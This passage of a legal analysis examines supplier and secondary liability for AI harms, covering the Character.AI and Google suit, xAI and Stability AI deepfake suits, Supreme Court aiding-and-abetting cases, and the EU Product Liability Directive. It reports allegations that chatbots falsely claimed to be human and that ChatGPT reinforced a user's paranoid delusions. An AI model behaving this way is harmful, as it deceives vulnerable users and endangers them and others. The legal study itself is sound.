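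The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had been engineers at Google. According to Garcia's allegations, as summarised by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the two men worked there on LaMDA, a language model trained on human dialogue. In 2021 they asked Google to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had warned that users might read too much into the model's words. But Google encouraged them both to stay and keep developing the technology. Shazeer and De Freitas began work on their own company while still at Google, left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

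In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran the app's model, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' model. Google rehired the founders, took on several other key employees and gave up its note.

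Unlike most licences in this field, this one let the larger company use the app maker's model. It came five months after Sewell's death, so it cannot have contributed to the death, but it mattered to Garcia as evidence of how close the two companies were. She alleged that the founders had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand, and that the 2024 deal left behind only "a shell of a company". If so, suing Character Technologies alone might have won her a judgment the company could not pay.

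### Why the judge let the claim against Google proceed

Google argued that the app contained no proprietary Google parts and that Google had not substantially participated in integrating any. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the two companies were "entirely separate". Judge Anne Conway nevertheless found Garcia's allegations sufficient under section 5 of the Restatement, which a Florida appeal court had already applied.

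Conway first asked whether Google had supplied a part at all. It had not if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She compared this to an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied the labels of brand-name drugs. The brand-name companies had not supplied a component just by having a label someone could copy. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development, which was enough to allege that it had supplied a part.

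On participation, Conway relied mainly on the cloud service. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed as a product without Google's chips, and Conway thought this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim. She contrasted it with a 2006 case in which a seat maker had designed car seats together with Saturn. The judge in that case found no substantial participation, because companies design most parts to work inside a finished product.

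The last questions were whether the app was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. Garcia objected to how human the chatbots seemed. They stuttered, displayed dots as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. She alleged that integrating the model in this form made the app defective and led her son to take the chatbot's words too seriously.

Conway's reasoning on participation is the weakest part of the ruling. The test in section 5 is whether the supplier took part in integrating its component into the *design* of the product. A chatbot needs chips to run, but it also needs electricity, and an electricity company doesn't help to design chatbots. The seat maker had at least worked on a design with its customer, and Conway didn't explain why supplying computing power counted for more. Garcia's allegation that Google had contributed technology to the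 app's design is much closer to what section 5 describes.

This matters most for companies that only rent out computers. Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable as a parts maker for supplying the digital infrastructure behind the app. But Conway treated the model technology as the component, and the computing service as evidence that Google had helped to integrate it. A cloud company that supplied no model technology could still argue that it had supplied no part. It could also argue more strongly that it had not taken part in the product if it offered everyone the same service, since Conway noted that Google had fitted its services to this customer's specific needs. She made that point when she allowed a separate claim for aiding and abetting.

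The component-parts rule also requires the finished item to be a product. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes Conway's answer that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the result more broadly in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that the model behind the app was a product under product liability law. But according to the passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about defects in the app, not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Goldman considers even that distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it does. The distinction would be harder to apply to a fake nude than to a conversation, because the picture is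 both the app's content and the injury. A defendant would call the picture expression, and the victim would reply that the app was defective because it lacked a filter.

Conway was ruling on motions to dismiss, a stage at which an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they plausibly make the defendant liable. Goldman's blog pointed out that Google might have fixed the problems its employees raised in 2021, or had reason to think Character Technologies had fixed them, and that the cloud service might look different once both sides had produced evidence. Before that happened in court, Garcia, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a part or helped to build the app, and a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

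The ruling also does not address the hardest problem in misuse cases, which is whether a supplier is liable when a user harms someone else. Sewell was both the user and the victim, so Garcia did not have to show that Google should have foreseen a stranger's crime, or that Google was still partly responsible despite that crime. And because her son died, she did not face American courts' reluctance to award damages for purely emotional harm.

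### Microsoft and ChatGPT

One claim against Microsoft involves harm to someone other than the chatbot's user. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California. Her son had killed her and then himself that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had spent months reinforcing his delusion that people around him, including his mother, were conspiring against him. Like Google in Garcia's case, Microsoft had invested in the chatbot's maker and supplied it with computing power. But the estate also alleges that Microsoft approved the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 even though it knew OpenAI had cut safety testing short.

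If the estate can prove this, it would have better evidence of participation than a cloud contract. Deciding whether a product is ready for the public is part of making it, and a company that can approve a release can presumably hold it back. But section 5 covers suppliers of parts, so Microsoft could answer that a partner with a say over a release has not supplied the model or integrated anything. The estate might do better to argue that Microsoft was careless in its own decision, because that claim does not require Microsoft to be a supplier.

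Adams never used ChatGPT, so her position resembles that of a person shown in a fake nude. But as alleged, her son was not using ChatGPT as a tool to hurt her. A ruling for her estate would help victims of misuse argue that a supplier owes a duty to outsiders, but it would help them much less in arguing that a user's deliberate plan doesn't break the chain of causation.

### The Tennessee teenagers' suit against xAI

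The Tennessee case began in December 2025, when an anonymous Instagram message warned a teenager, Jane Doe 1 in the court papers, that someone she knew was sharing sexual pictures of her on the messaging platform Discord. The acquaintance had made them from ordinary photographs, including one from her school's homecoming and one that appeared to be from her yearbook. The same Discord server held images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month and searched his phone. They found that he had traded the images for sexual material of other minors, according to the Associated Press report *Tenn. teenagers sue Musk's xAI claiming image-generator made sexually explicit images*.

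Lieff Cabraser's *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), the complaint that the teenagers' lawyers filed in March, links an unnamed app to xAI. The police told the mother of another plaintiff that he had used a phone app that reached xAI's technology. The lawyers alleged that the app was a licensee of xAI, or had bought access to Grok some other way, and that xAI used it as a "cut-out or middleman" to profit from illegal images while shielding itself from liability. They also alleged that xAI had never handed out copies of Grok, so its own servers must have produced every image and sent it to the app.

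The lawyers made the claims about the licence and the servers "on information and belief", a phrase American lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove. The plaintiffs cite xAI's announcement of an interface that lets outside developers use its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, but that announcement is dated 28 January 2026, about a month after the arrest. The offender made his images in the second half of 2025, so if the app used Grok then, it must have had access some other way.

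The plaintiffs' lawyers describe image generation in a way that makes xAI look like a manufacturer. In their account, a user uploads a photograph and types a request, and the model refines visual static into a picture through a series of steps the user doesn't control. The plaintiffs call the result the model's own creation, so three of their thirteen claims accuse xAI itself of producing, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material under federal law. The component-parts defence doesn't answer those claims, because they concern xAI's own handling of illegal images rather than a defect in a product. Unlike the strict-liability claim for defective design, however, they require proof of knowledge.

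### What the teenagers would have to prove

The product claims could succeed under section 5 if a defect in Grok itself caused harm, or if xAI helped integrate Grok into a defective app.

Proving a defect in the model looks easier. The complaint lists safeguards that the plaintiffs call industry standard:

- removing sexual material from the training data
- hiring outsiders to attack the model before release
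- rejecting requests that contain certain words
- giving the model standing instructions that users can't override
- checking each finished image before the user sees it

If other companies used these and xAI didn't, the plaintiffs can point to a safer design. The plaintiffs also argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults can't be prevented from making them of children. If that is right, xAI could have prevented sexual images of children only by blocking all sexual images, including the "spicy" content it advertised. xAI could reply that the plaintiffs are asking it to remove a lawful feature. A jury might consider the loss of that feature small compared with the harm, especially when the feature works on photographs of real people.

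Some evidence suggests that other companies can refuse such requests. Google and OpenAI both updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. But when NPR tested their chatbots in July 2026, both refused the instruction "put her in a bikini", Michigan Public reported. The Wyoming plaintiff's lawyer says investigators told her client that her stepfather chose Grok because it responded to his prompts more readily than other models did. This account helps with causation because it suggests that stricter models had been an obstacle to him. However, it is second-hand and concerns someone who used Grok directly.

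The plaintiffs would find it harder to prove that xAI helped build the outside app. A licence and access to servers show that xAI had a customer, but not that it helped choose the app's features or write its instructions. The plaintiffs could borrow Conway's reasoning and argue that the app couldn't make images without xAI's servers. But any app that sends requests to a hosted model depends on the model developer's computers. If that were enough, a developer would count as a participant in each of its customers' products, and section 5 would protect almost no hosted models. A judge would probably want evidence that xAI worked on this particular app.

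The "cut-out" allegation could supply what is missing. A cut-out is usually an intermediary that someone uses to hide their own role. If xAI set up or encouraged the app to sell images it did not want to sell under its own name, a court would have little reason to treat xAI as a distant supplier. The useful evidence would be in xAI's files, including what the app's owners told xAI about their plans, how the two split the revenue, and whether xAI filtered requests from outside apps less strictly than requests to its own chatbot. An ordinary contract that any developer could sign would be evidence that xAI was only a distant supplier, even if xAI earned money from it.

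### The July amendment and Stability AI

The plaintiffs weakened the "cut-out" theory in July 2026, when they traced the Tennessee offender's app to Stability AI's image tools. That link is hard to reconcile with the March complaint unless the app used both companies' models. The new complaint also proposes two nationwide classes. According to Lieff Cabraser, one covers people whose childhood images were altered through xAI's Grok, and the other covers those whose images were altered through apps built on Stability AI's models. The two plaintiffs who joined in July allege that the offenders used Grok itself, so xAI would struggle to argue that it was a parts supplier in their cases.

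The claim against Stability AI is a better test of the component rule. The company's customers download its model, so its servers weren't used to make the Tennessee images. Unless Stability AI worked with the app's maker, the plaintiffs probably can't show that it took part in the product and will have to prove that the model was defective when the company released it.

The plaintiffs' argument starts with how Stability AI trained the model. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* cites a 2023 Stanford study of the web-crawled dataset behind Stable Diffusion. The dataset contained a significant amount of explicit material, including child sexual abuse material. Version 1.0 came with a classifier, a program meant to block such images, but what the model had learned made it easier for other developers to make versions that bypassed the block. The plaintiffs say Stability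 AI knew all this when it gave up the stronger protections of version 2.0.

Stability AI could answer that whoever removed the classifier created the danger. A similar defence succeeded in the older furnace case, where the factory that bought the furnace had built the pit the worker fell into. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the classifier only hid an ability the model already had, whereas the pit was not part of the furnace as supplied. Much depends on which version the app used and what its maker changed. If the app ran a later release largely unaltered, version 2.0 is strong evidence that Stability AI could have supplied something safer. If someone had retrained the model on new sexual images, it would be much less clear that Stability AI's choices caused the harm.

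It would be odd if Stable Diffusion stopped counting as a part because Stability AI had given it to everyone. Stability AI might also cite Conway's remarks on LaMDA, since she held that Google did not supply a part merely by making technology public. But she was discussing similar technology, which another company could imitate. An app maker that downloads Stable Diffusion runs the file Stability AI released, or an altered copy of it, which is much more like buying a valve than copying a drug label.

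### What xAI has answered, and the other Grok suits

xAI has said little publicly about the Tennessee plaintiffs' claims. It didn't reply when the Associated Press asked for comment on the March complaint. In January it had said on X that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that it reported accounts seeking child sexual exploitation material to the police as necessary. Its most detailed argument, from its own suit against a Grok user, puts the blame on the user. It doesn't deal with whether xAI must answer for an outside app, or for a missing safeguard.

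AI Law Wiki's *Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) recorded that by April the court had not assigned a judge and xAI had not filed a response. The July complaint replaced the original. No reported ruling in the case decides whether xAI or Stability AI can rely on the component-parts defence.

This case is easy to confuse with others about Grok, one of which has gone further in the same court. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* describes four plaintiffs, three of whom say Grok altered photographs they had posted on X and published the results. The Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports another suit.

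| Suit | Main allegation | Is there an outside app? | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee teenagers and two later plaintiffs | People they knew used AI to make sexual images from their childhood photographs | Yes for the three teenagers, no for the two later plaintiffs | Amended complaint in July 2026, adding Stability AI |
| Four plaintiffs before Judge P. Casey Pitts | Grok made sexual images of them without consent | No | The judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
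| Childhood abuse survivor | xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse and Grok generated new ones | No | Filed in August 2026 |

xAI's main argument before Judge Pitts was about contract. It said that the three X users had accepted terms requiring them to sue in northern Texas, and that they had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms. It also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests. His ruling settles where and when that case goes ahead, and has no bearing on supplier liability. The contract argument would not obviously work against the Tennessee teenagers anyway, because their claims don't arise from anything they did as users of X.

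### How much involvement should count

In Conway, hosting was used as evidence that a supplier had helped to build a product, but that argument poorly suits a service that merely runs what someone else designed. The Tennessee plaintiffs argued in their March complaint that hosting meant xAI produced the images itself. That argument suits hosting better, because the company's own machines perform the harmful act, whatever part it played in designing the app. A host can also correct its model for every customer at once, as the changes at Google and OpenAI suggest, whereas Stability AI can't recall copies people have already downloaded. No court has yet decided whether processing each request makes a developer a participant under section 5.

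Customisation is better evidence of participation, but here too it matters what the supplier did. Google allegedly adapted its cloud service to Character Technologies' needs. A supplier that adapts computing capacity learns that its customer is growing, but not necessarily that the customer's chatbots claim to be human. An engineer who helps an app maker tune how a chatbot talks, or which pictures an image tool will produce, learns about the danger and can do something about it. The participation view is most convincing when the supplier helped make the decision that caused the harm, and much less so when it helped with something else. A company that advised an image app only on speed should not owe damages for a missing filter merely because it worked on the product.

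That narrower test would also reduce the risk that suppliers stop helping their customers. A developer's safety team could advise an app maker on filters without taking responsibility for the app maker's payment system or advertising. The developer would still run some risk of liability for bad advice, but the alternative is to let the app maker guess without any. Courts would have to examine who decided what, which would make lawsuits slower and more expensive. They already do this with physical products, as in *DeLeon*, where the question was who had put the shaker bin beneath a dangerous shaft.

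A supplier can be liable under section 5 without knowing that the product is defective. Google's internal warnings about LaMDA were important to Garcia's separate claim for aiding and abetting. A developer that sells a sound model on standard terms keeps the section 5 defence even if it knows that its customer runs an undressing app, so a victim would need some other claim against it.

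## The view that a tool maker should answer when it knows of the misuse

A developer that knows its customer runs an undressing app, and keeps supplying it, seems to deserve some blame even if its model is sound and it did not help design the app. The usual legal basis for holding such a company liable is *secondary liability*, which makes someone pay for helping or encouraging another person's wrong. Its main form is aiding and abetting. On this view, a company that sells a tool with many lawful uses should not pay for every customer's crime, but it should pay if it knows what a customer is doing and keeps helping.

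### What the victim must prove

American courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeal decision about a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner had spent years keeping accounts and typing letters for his trade in stolen goods. She was not at the scene and knew nothing of the killing, but the court held her liable for it, because she had knowingly helped the business and violence was a foreseeable part of it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) breaks the *Halberstam* test into three steps:

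1. The person the defendant helped committed a wrong that injured someone.
2. When it helped, the defendant was generally aware that it was playing a role in something unlawful.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself.

The wrongdoer in the first step can be the app maker instead of the user. If the app maker breaks the law by offering an undressing app, the victim can accuse the model company of aiding the app maker. This is often easier than accusing it of aiding users, because the model company needs to have known about one business customer rather than thousands of strangers.

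Most cases are decided at the third step, where *Halberstam* lists six factors. The table applies them to two developers of image models.

| Factor | Its model is free to download | It hosts the model for an app and has received a specific complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature of the wrong | Making a sexual image, which few users could do without such a tool | The same |
| Amount of help | Large, because the model makes the picture | Large, and repeated with every request |
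| Presence at the time | None | Its servers make the image |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Usually none | A continuing contract with the app maker |
| State of mind | Knows that some people misuse the model | Knows what this app does |
| Duration of help | Ends with the release | Lasts as long as the service |

Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weak proof of one requires stronger proof of the other.

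### Why knowing that some users do harm is usually not enough

*Taamneh* arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American antiterrorism statute. They alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS videos to likely viewers.

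All nine justices ruled for the companies. They accepted that the family had met the first two steps, since ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they played some role in its activities. The claim failed at the third step. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that ISIS had planned the attack on their platforms. The complaint was mostly about a failure to act, and the Court required a strong showing of both assistance and guilty knowledge before it would treat such a failure as aiding. It also found no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal purposes. The Court reasoned that otherwise any communications provider would be liable for any wrong merely because it knew that wrongdoers used its service.

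A company that knows some people use its general chatbot to write fraudulent emails could rely on most of this reasoning. *Taamneh* is harder to apply to an image model. The gunman in that case did not use Twitter to carry out the shooting, whereas the user makes the fake nude with the model. The platforms also carried videos made by others, while the model produces the picture itself, which looks more like an act than a failure to act. The developer could answer that its servers respond automatically to millions of requests and that no employee saw this one. It is unclear whether a court would find that a company knows about a request that only its servers have processed.

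Two years later the Court took a similar approach to guns. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler over weapons that reached its drug cartels. Howe reports in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that Mexico says 70 to 90 percent of the guns its police recover at crime scenes came from the United States. A 2005 federal law shields gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes, so Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws, arguing that the makers had aided dealers' illegal sales.

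In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act that advances the crime and intent to bring it about. The Court had little doubt that the gun makers knew of some illegal sales. But Mexico had not named the dealers, and it alleged only that the makers supplied rogue dealers on the same terms as honest ones, which Kagan called indifference. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, says the standard is arguably quite high for such an early stage of a case. It also sees room for a more specific claim, in which the plaintiff shows that a particular maker helped a particular dealer with particular sales.

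The appeals court that Kagan's opinion reversed had imagined such a case, in which a gun manufacturer stands at the border and watches its guns pass through a distributor and a dealer to ten customers, eight of them known cartel agents. The manufacturer then refills the dealer's order and adjusts its advertisements to suit the cartel. The Supreme Court didn't think Mexico had alleged anything like this, partly because the manufacturers sold to distributors and dealt with dealers only indirectly.

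A developer that hosts a model for outside apps can be much closer to its customers. It signs up each app maker itself and may see from the traffic that most of an app's requests are to undress people. *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a drug case that Kagan discussed, suggests how a supplier of lawful goods can become an accomplice. A mail-order company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed and encouraged him to buy in bulk. By analogy, a developer that sees an app's undressing requests multiply and offers the app maker a volume discount would have trouble claiming indifference.

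### Cox and the narrower rule in copyright

In a copyright case against the internet provider Cox Communications, an appeal court held that supplying a product to someone known to intend infringement was enough to make the supplier liable for contributing to it. Cox, which had about six million subscribers, had received more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally, but had cut off only a handful of those subscribers. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The appeal court upheld Cox's liability for contributing to the infringement but ordered a new trial on the amount.

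The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts or tailored the service to infringement. Cox had done neither. The law professor Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeal courts had used for over 50 years, which made a party liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

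Ochoa traces the encouragement route to a 1911 Supreme Court case about a silent film of *Ben Hur*. The film's maker, which had no right to adapt the novel, argued that it had only sold reels to dealers and that other people put on the shows. The Court held it liable because it had advertised the film for that use. An app advertised for undressing classmates would be liable for the same reason. A general image model's maker would usually not be liable under either route. *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes that AI developers are unlikely to be liable when users choose on their own to generate infringing material. It notes that *Cox* protects even companies whose continuing relationship with customers could let them monitor those customers.

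The ruling affected AI lawsuits within months. News publishers dropped their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to its users' infringement, and a judge dismissed it permanently. He also refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory infringement claims against Microsoft because they had not shown good cause, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

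Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two early rulings that reached the opposite result at the pleading stage. In one, authors alleged that the chip company NVIDIA had given customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA replied that its AI toolkit had many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. A victim of an image tool's misuse could likewise base a claim on one feature, such as an undressing mode, rather than on the whole model.

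In the other case, a photographer sent Twitter over 100 notices about his pictures, and Twitter allegedly did nothing. The judge let his claims proceed, reasoning that Cox, unlike Twitter, had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, since ignoring a notice doesn't encourage infringement or tailor a service to it.

None of the three Supreme Court rulings directly governs a claim over a fake nude. Two interpret federal statutes, one on terrorism and one on guns, and *Cox* concerns copyright. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in *Taamneh* that its reasoning might not carry over to other settings. State courts, which decide most injury law, can require less than intent, and many require only that the defendant knew of the wrong and gave substantial help. But the Supreme Court drew on the same common law that state courts use,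 so defendants will cite its rulings, and Mann expects *Cox* to feature in disputes about AI.

### Why Google could not rely on Taamneh

When Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, she accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies as well as supplying part of its app. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google replied that investing in a company and selling it services was not enough. Judge Conway let the aiding and abetting claim proceed.

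Conway thought the employees' warnings about Google's earlier model, LaMDA, supported an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. She distinguished Google's assistance from Twitter's in *Taamneh* because anyone could open a Twitter account, while Google's cloud services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs, as Eric Goldman's blog reports.

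The distinction is sound but limited. Google knew its customer individually, and Garcia's claim concerned one company's product, so she did not have to connect Google to many anonymous users. The inference about knowledge is weaker because the employees were discussing LaMDA, not Character Technologies' app, and knowing that a technology is risky is different from knowing that a particular product is defective.

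Conway ruled two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Smith & Wesson*. Under Kagan's reasoning, Google could have argued that it never wanted the app to be defective. It could also have drawn on *Cox*, where tailoring means fitting a service to the wrongdoing. Google allegedly fitted its service to a customer, as any large supplier does. Because the case settled, no court ruled on these arguments.

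### The Federal Trade Commission and Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can pursue tool makers without proving intent. Under its *means and instrumentalities* theory, a company breaks the federal ban on deceptive practices if it gives others the means to deceive consumers, even if it never deals with those consumers. The classic example is a supplier who gives retailers false labels to put on goods.

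In September 2024 the FTC applied the theory to Rytr, a small company whose AI writing tool could write dozens of kinds of text, including customer reviews. A subscriber could enter a few words and receive a detailed review with specific claims the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC alleged that Rytr had provided the means to deceive shoppers, and separately that the service was unfair because it was likely to be used only to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop selling any service that generates reviews.

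Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. They objected that the complaint didn't allege that anyone had posted one of the reviews, and that a tool's potential for fraud did not make its supplier guilty of fraud. Honest customers might also want help drafting a review. After a change of administration, Ferguson became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. It said that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

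The FTC's first position was strongest where the tool invented facts. A button that makes up experiences with a toaster is fairly close to a false label, unlike a general writing assistant that polishes a customer's real opinion of it. Still, tens of thousands of reviews from one account are suspicious but don't prove that anybody read them. The FTC could have built a better case by tracing some of them to a shopping site. Now that the order is gone, victims can cite little from *Rytr*, and private victims could not have sued under that federal statute anyway.

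### Laws aimed at the tools themselves

Legislatures can avoid the argument about intent by regulating the tool. Minnesota has banned "nudify" apps and websites, which alter an image of an identifiable person to make that person appear naked. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, and the penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The law applies to the company that offers the tool, regardless of who typed the request. xAI describes it as strict liability with no safe harbour. If that is right, a company could owe the penalty even if it didn't know about the image and had reasonable filters. In the hypothetical case from the first section, the app maker is clearly exposed to liability. The model company's position is less certain because it may host the model that makes the picture but doesn't give the public direct access to the app.

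xAI sued to block the law in late July. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports. In early September he refused a longer-lasting injunction too, finding that xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He said "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The law therefore stays in force while the case continues, but those findings don't settle whether it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech.

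xAI's objections on that point are serious. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) describes its argument that the ban could cover shirtless men, harmless swimwear pictures and satire, such as an image of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. Techdirt, no friend of xAI, adds that the ban is not limited to pictures made without consent and might cover people who edit photographs of themselves. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an earlier version of the bill and now opposes the law. xAI calculates that 100,000 such images would cost a company $50 billion. A penalty on that scale gives a company good reason to remove the feature altogether, which may be what the legislature wanted, but it does nothing to distinguish a careful company from a careless one.

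California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, still bases liability on the defendant's state of mind but makes it easier to prove. People shown in sexual deepfakes can sue anyone who knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, making or sharing the images without their consent. *Recklessly* means ignoring a serious risk, which is easier to prove than knowledge. The law also covers companies that keep deepfake pornography services running, such as web hosts and payment processors. If such a company receives evidence of what a customer is doing and doesn't stop serving that customer within 30 days, a court presumes that the company had the required state of mind. Public prosecutors can sue as well.

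The presumption works well against a model company that hosts its model for an undressing app. Once a victim or prosecutor sends the evidence, the company has 30 days to cut the app off. A developer that handed over a copy of its model years ago has nothing to switch off, and it is doubtful whether it is providing a service at all. The presumption is also less useful against a general image tool, because the victim would first have to show that the tool counts as a deepfake pornography service.

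### Does a knowledge test reward a company for not looking?

A knowledge test is appealing because it holds companies responsible for choices they actually made and lets a developer offer a general tool without researching every customer. It also applies when the company can do something useful, since a developer that knows which app is causing harm can drop it and leave the others alone. Strict liability for every misuse would not show the developer which app to drop.

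But a company can avoid knowing about risks by not looking for them. Garcia's best evidence of what Google knew came from its own employees' safety warnings. If Google had never examined the risks, Conway would have had less reason to infer that it knew about them. A lawyer who read only that part of the ruling might advise a developer to ask its safety staff fewer questions, or at least to keep their answers out of writing.

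The law traditionally treats *willful blindness* as equivalent to knowledge. The Supreme Court did so in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Ochoa explains that the test requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. A developer that switched off its logging after receiving repeated complaints about an app would probably meet the test. But a company is more likely to stay ignorant by never building any monitoring, which probably would not meet it.

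A notice system is a better answer to part of the problem. Under a 1998 copyright statute, websites that host users' material keep their legal protection only if they remove infringing items after a complaint. They need not search for infringement, but they must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. A similar system for AI would let victims give a developer the knowledge it had failed to gather. It would work best against an app or user that keeps causing harm, but it would do little for the first victim, who can complain only once the picture exists.

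Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the *Cox* majority had removed this system's incentives. She wrote that Congress had given providers a reason to take reasonable steps against infringement, and the copyright scholar Goldstein quotes that passage with approval in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* summarises her fear that providers will now escape liability even if they do nothing to police their subscribers. The law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, agree that the majority distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent", but they warn critics not to overlook the broader context.

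An advantage of an intention test over a knowledge test is that a developer can investigate misuse without creating evidence against itself. Cox's efforts to discourage piracy, however half-hearted, counted in its favour, whereas Google's internal warnings counted against it. But under an intention test, a developer that does nothing about misuse will usually be just as safe from liability.

The objection is strongest if knowledge is the only route to liability. A developer that never looked for misuse could still be liable in negligence for failing to look. Legislatures could also protect companies that run reasonable checks and act on what they find. A developer that ran no checks, or ignored an app its checks had flagged, would not have that protection.

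## The view that every company in the chain should owe the victim in full

Supporters of joint and several liability want every company that supplied a defective product to owe the victim the whole loss, so that the victim doesn't bear the share of a user who can't pay. The European Union has adopted this rule for software, including AI. Many American states have limited or abolished it since the 1980s.

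### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and, like them, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. Each member state must write the Directive's rules into its own law, generally without making them stricter or more lenient. Victims must sue under that national law because they can't sue under the Directive itself.

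The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the first published text, which had excluded that day. The 1985 rules still govern older products. But a product counts as new after a substantial modification, even if that modification is a software update, so an image generator launched in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major overhaul.

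The Directive treats software as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. This applies whether the software runs on the user's phone or on a distant server, so a developer that hosts its model can't avoid liability by calling it a service. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and a company builds it into a paid app, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for the model's defects. A business that gives its model away to attract paying customers would have trouble using the exemption, since supplying something free of charge can still be commercial. The exemption also covers only software that anyone may freely run, change and pass on, and many models described as open have licences that forbid certain uses.

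### Components, manufacturers and control

A *component* is anything that forms part of a product or connects with it, including intangible items. A model inside an app fits this definition whether the app maker holds a copy or sends each request to the developer's servers. A "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, is also a component. This definition, read literally, might include rented computing power. But the company renting it out would be liable only if its service was defective, and a service that runs a dangerous app correctly is not defective.

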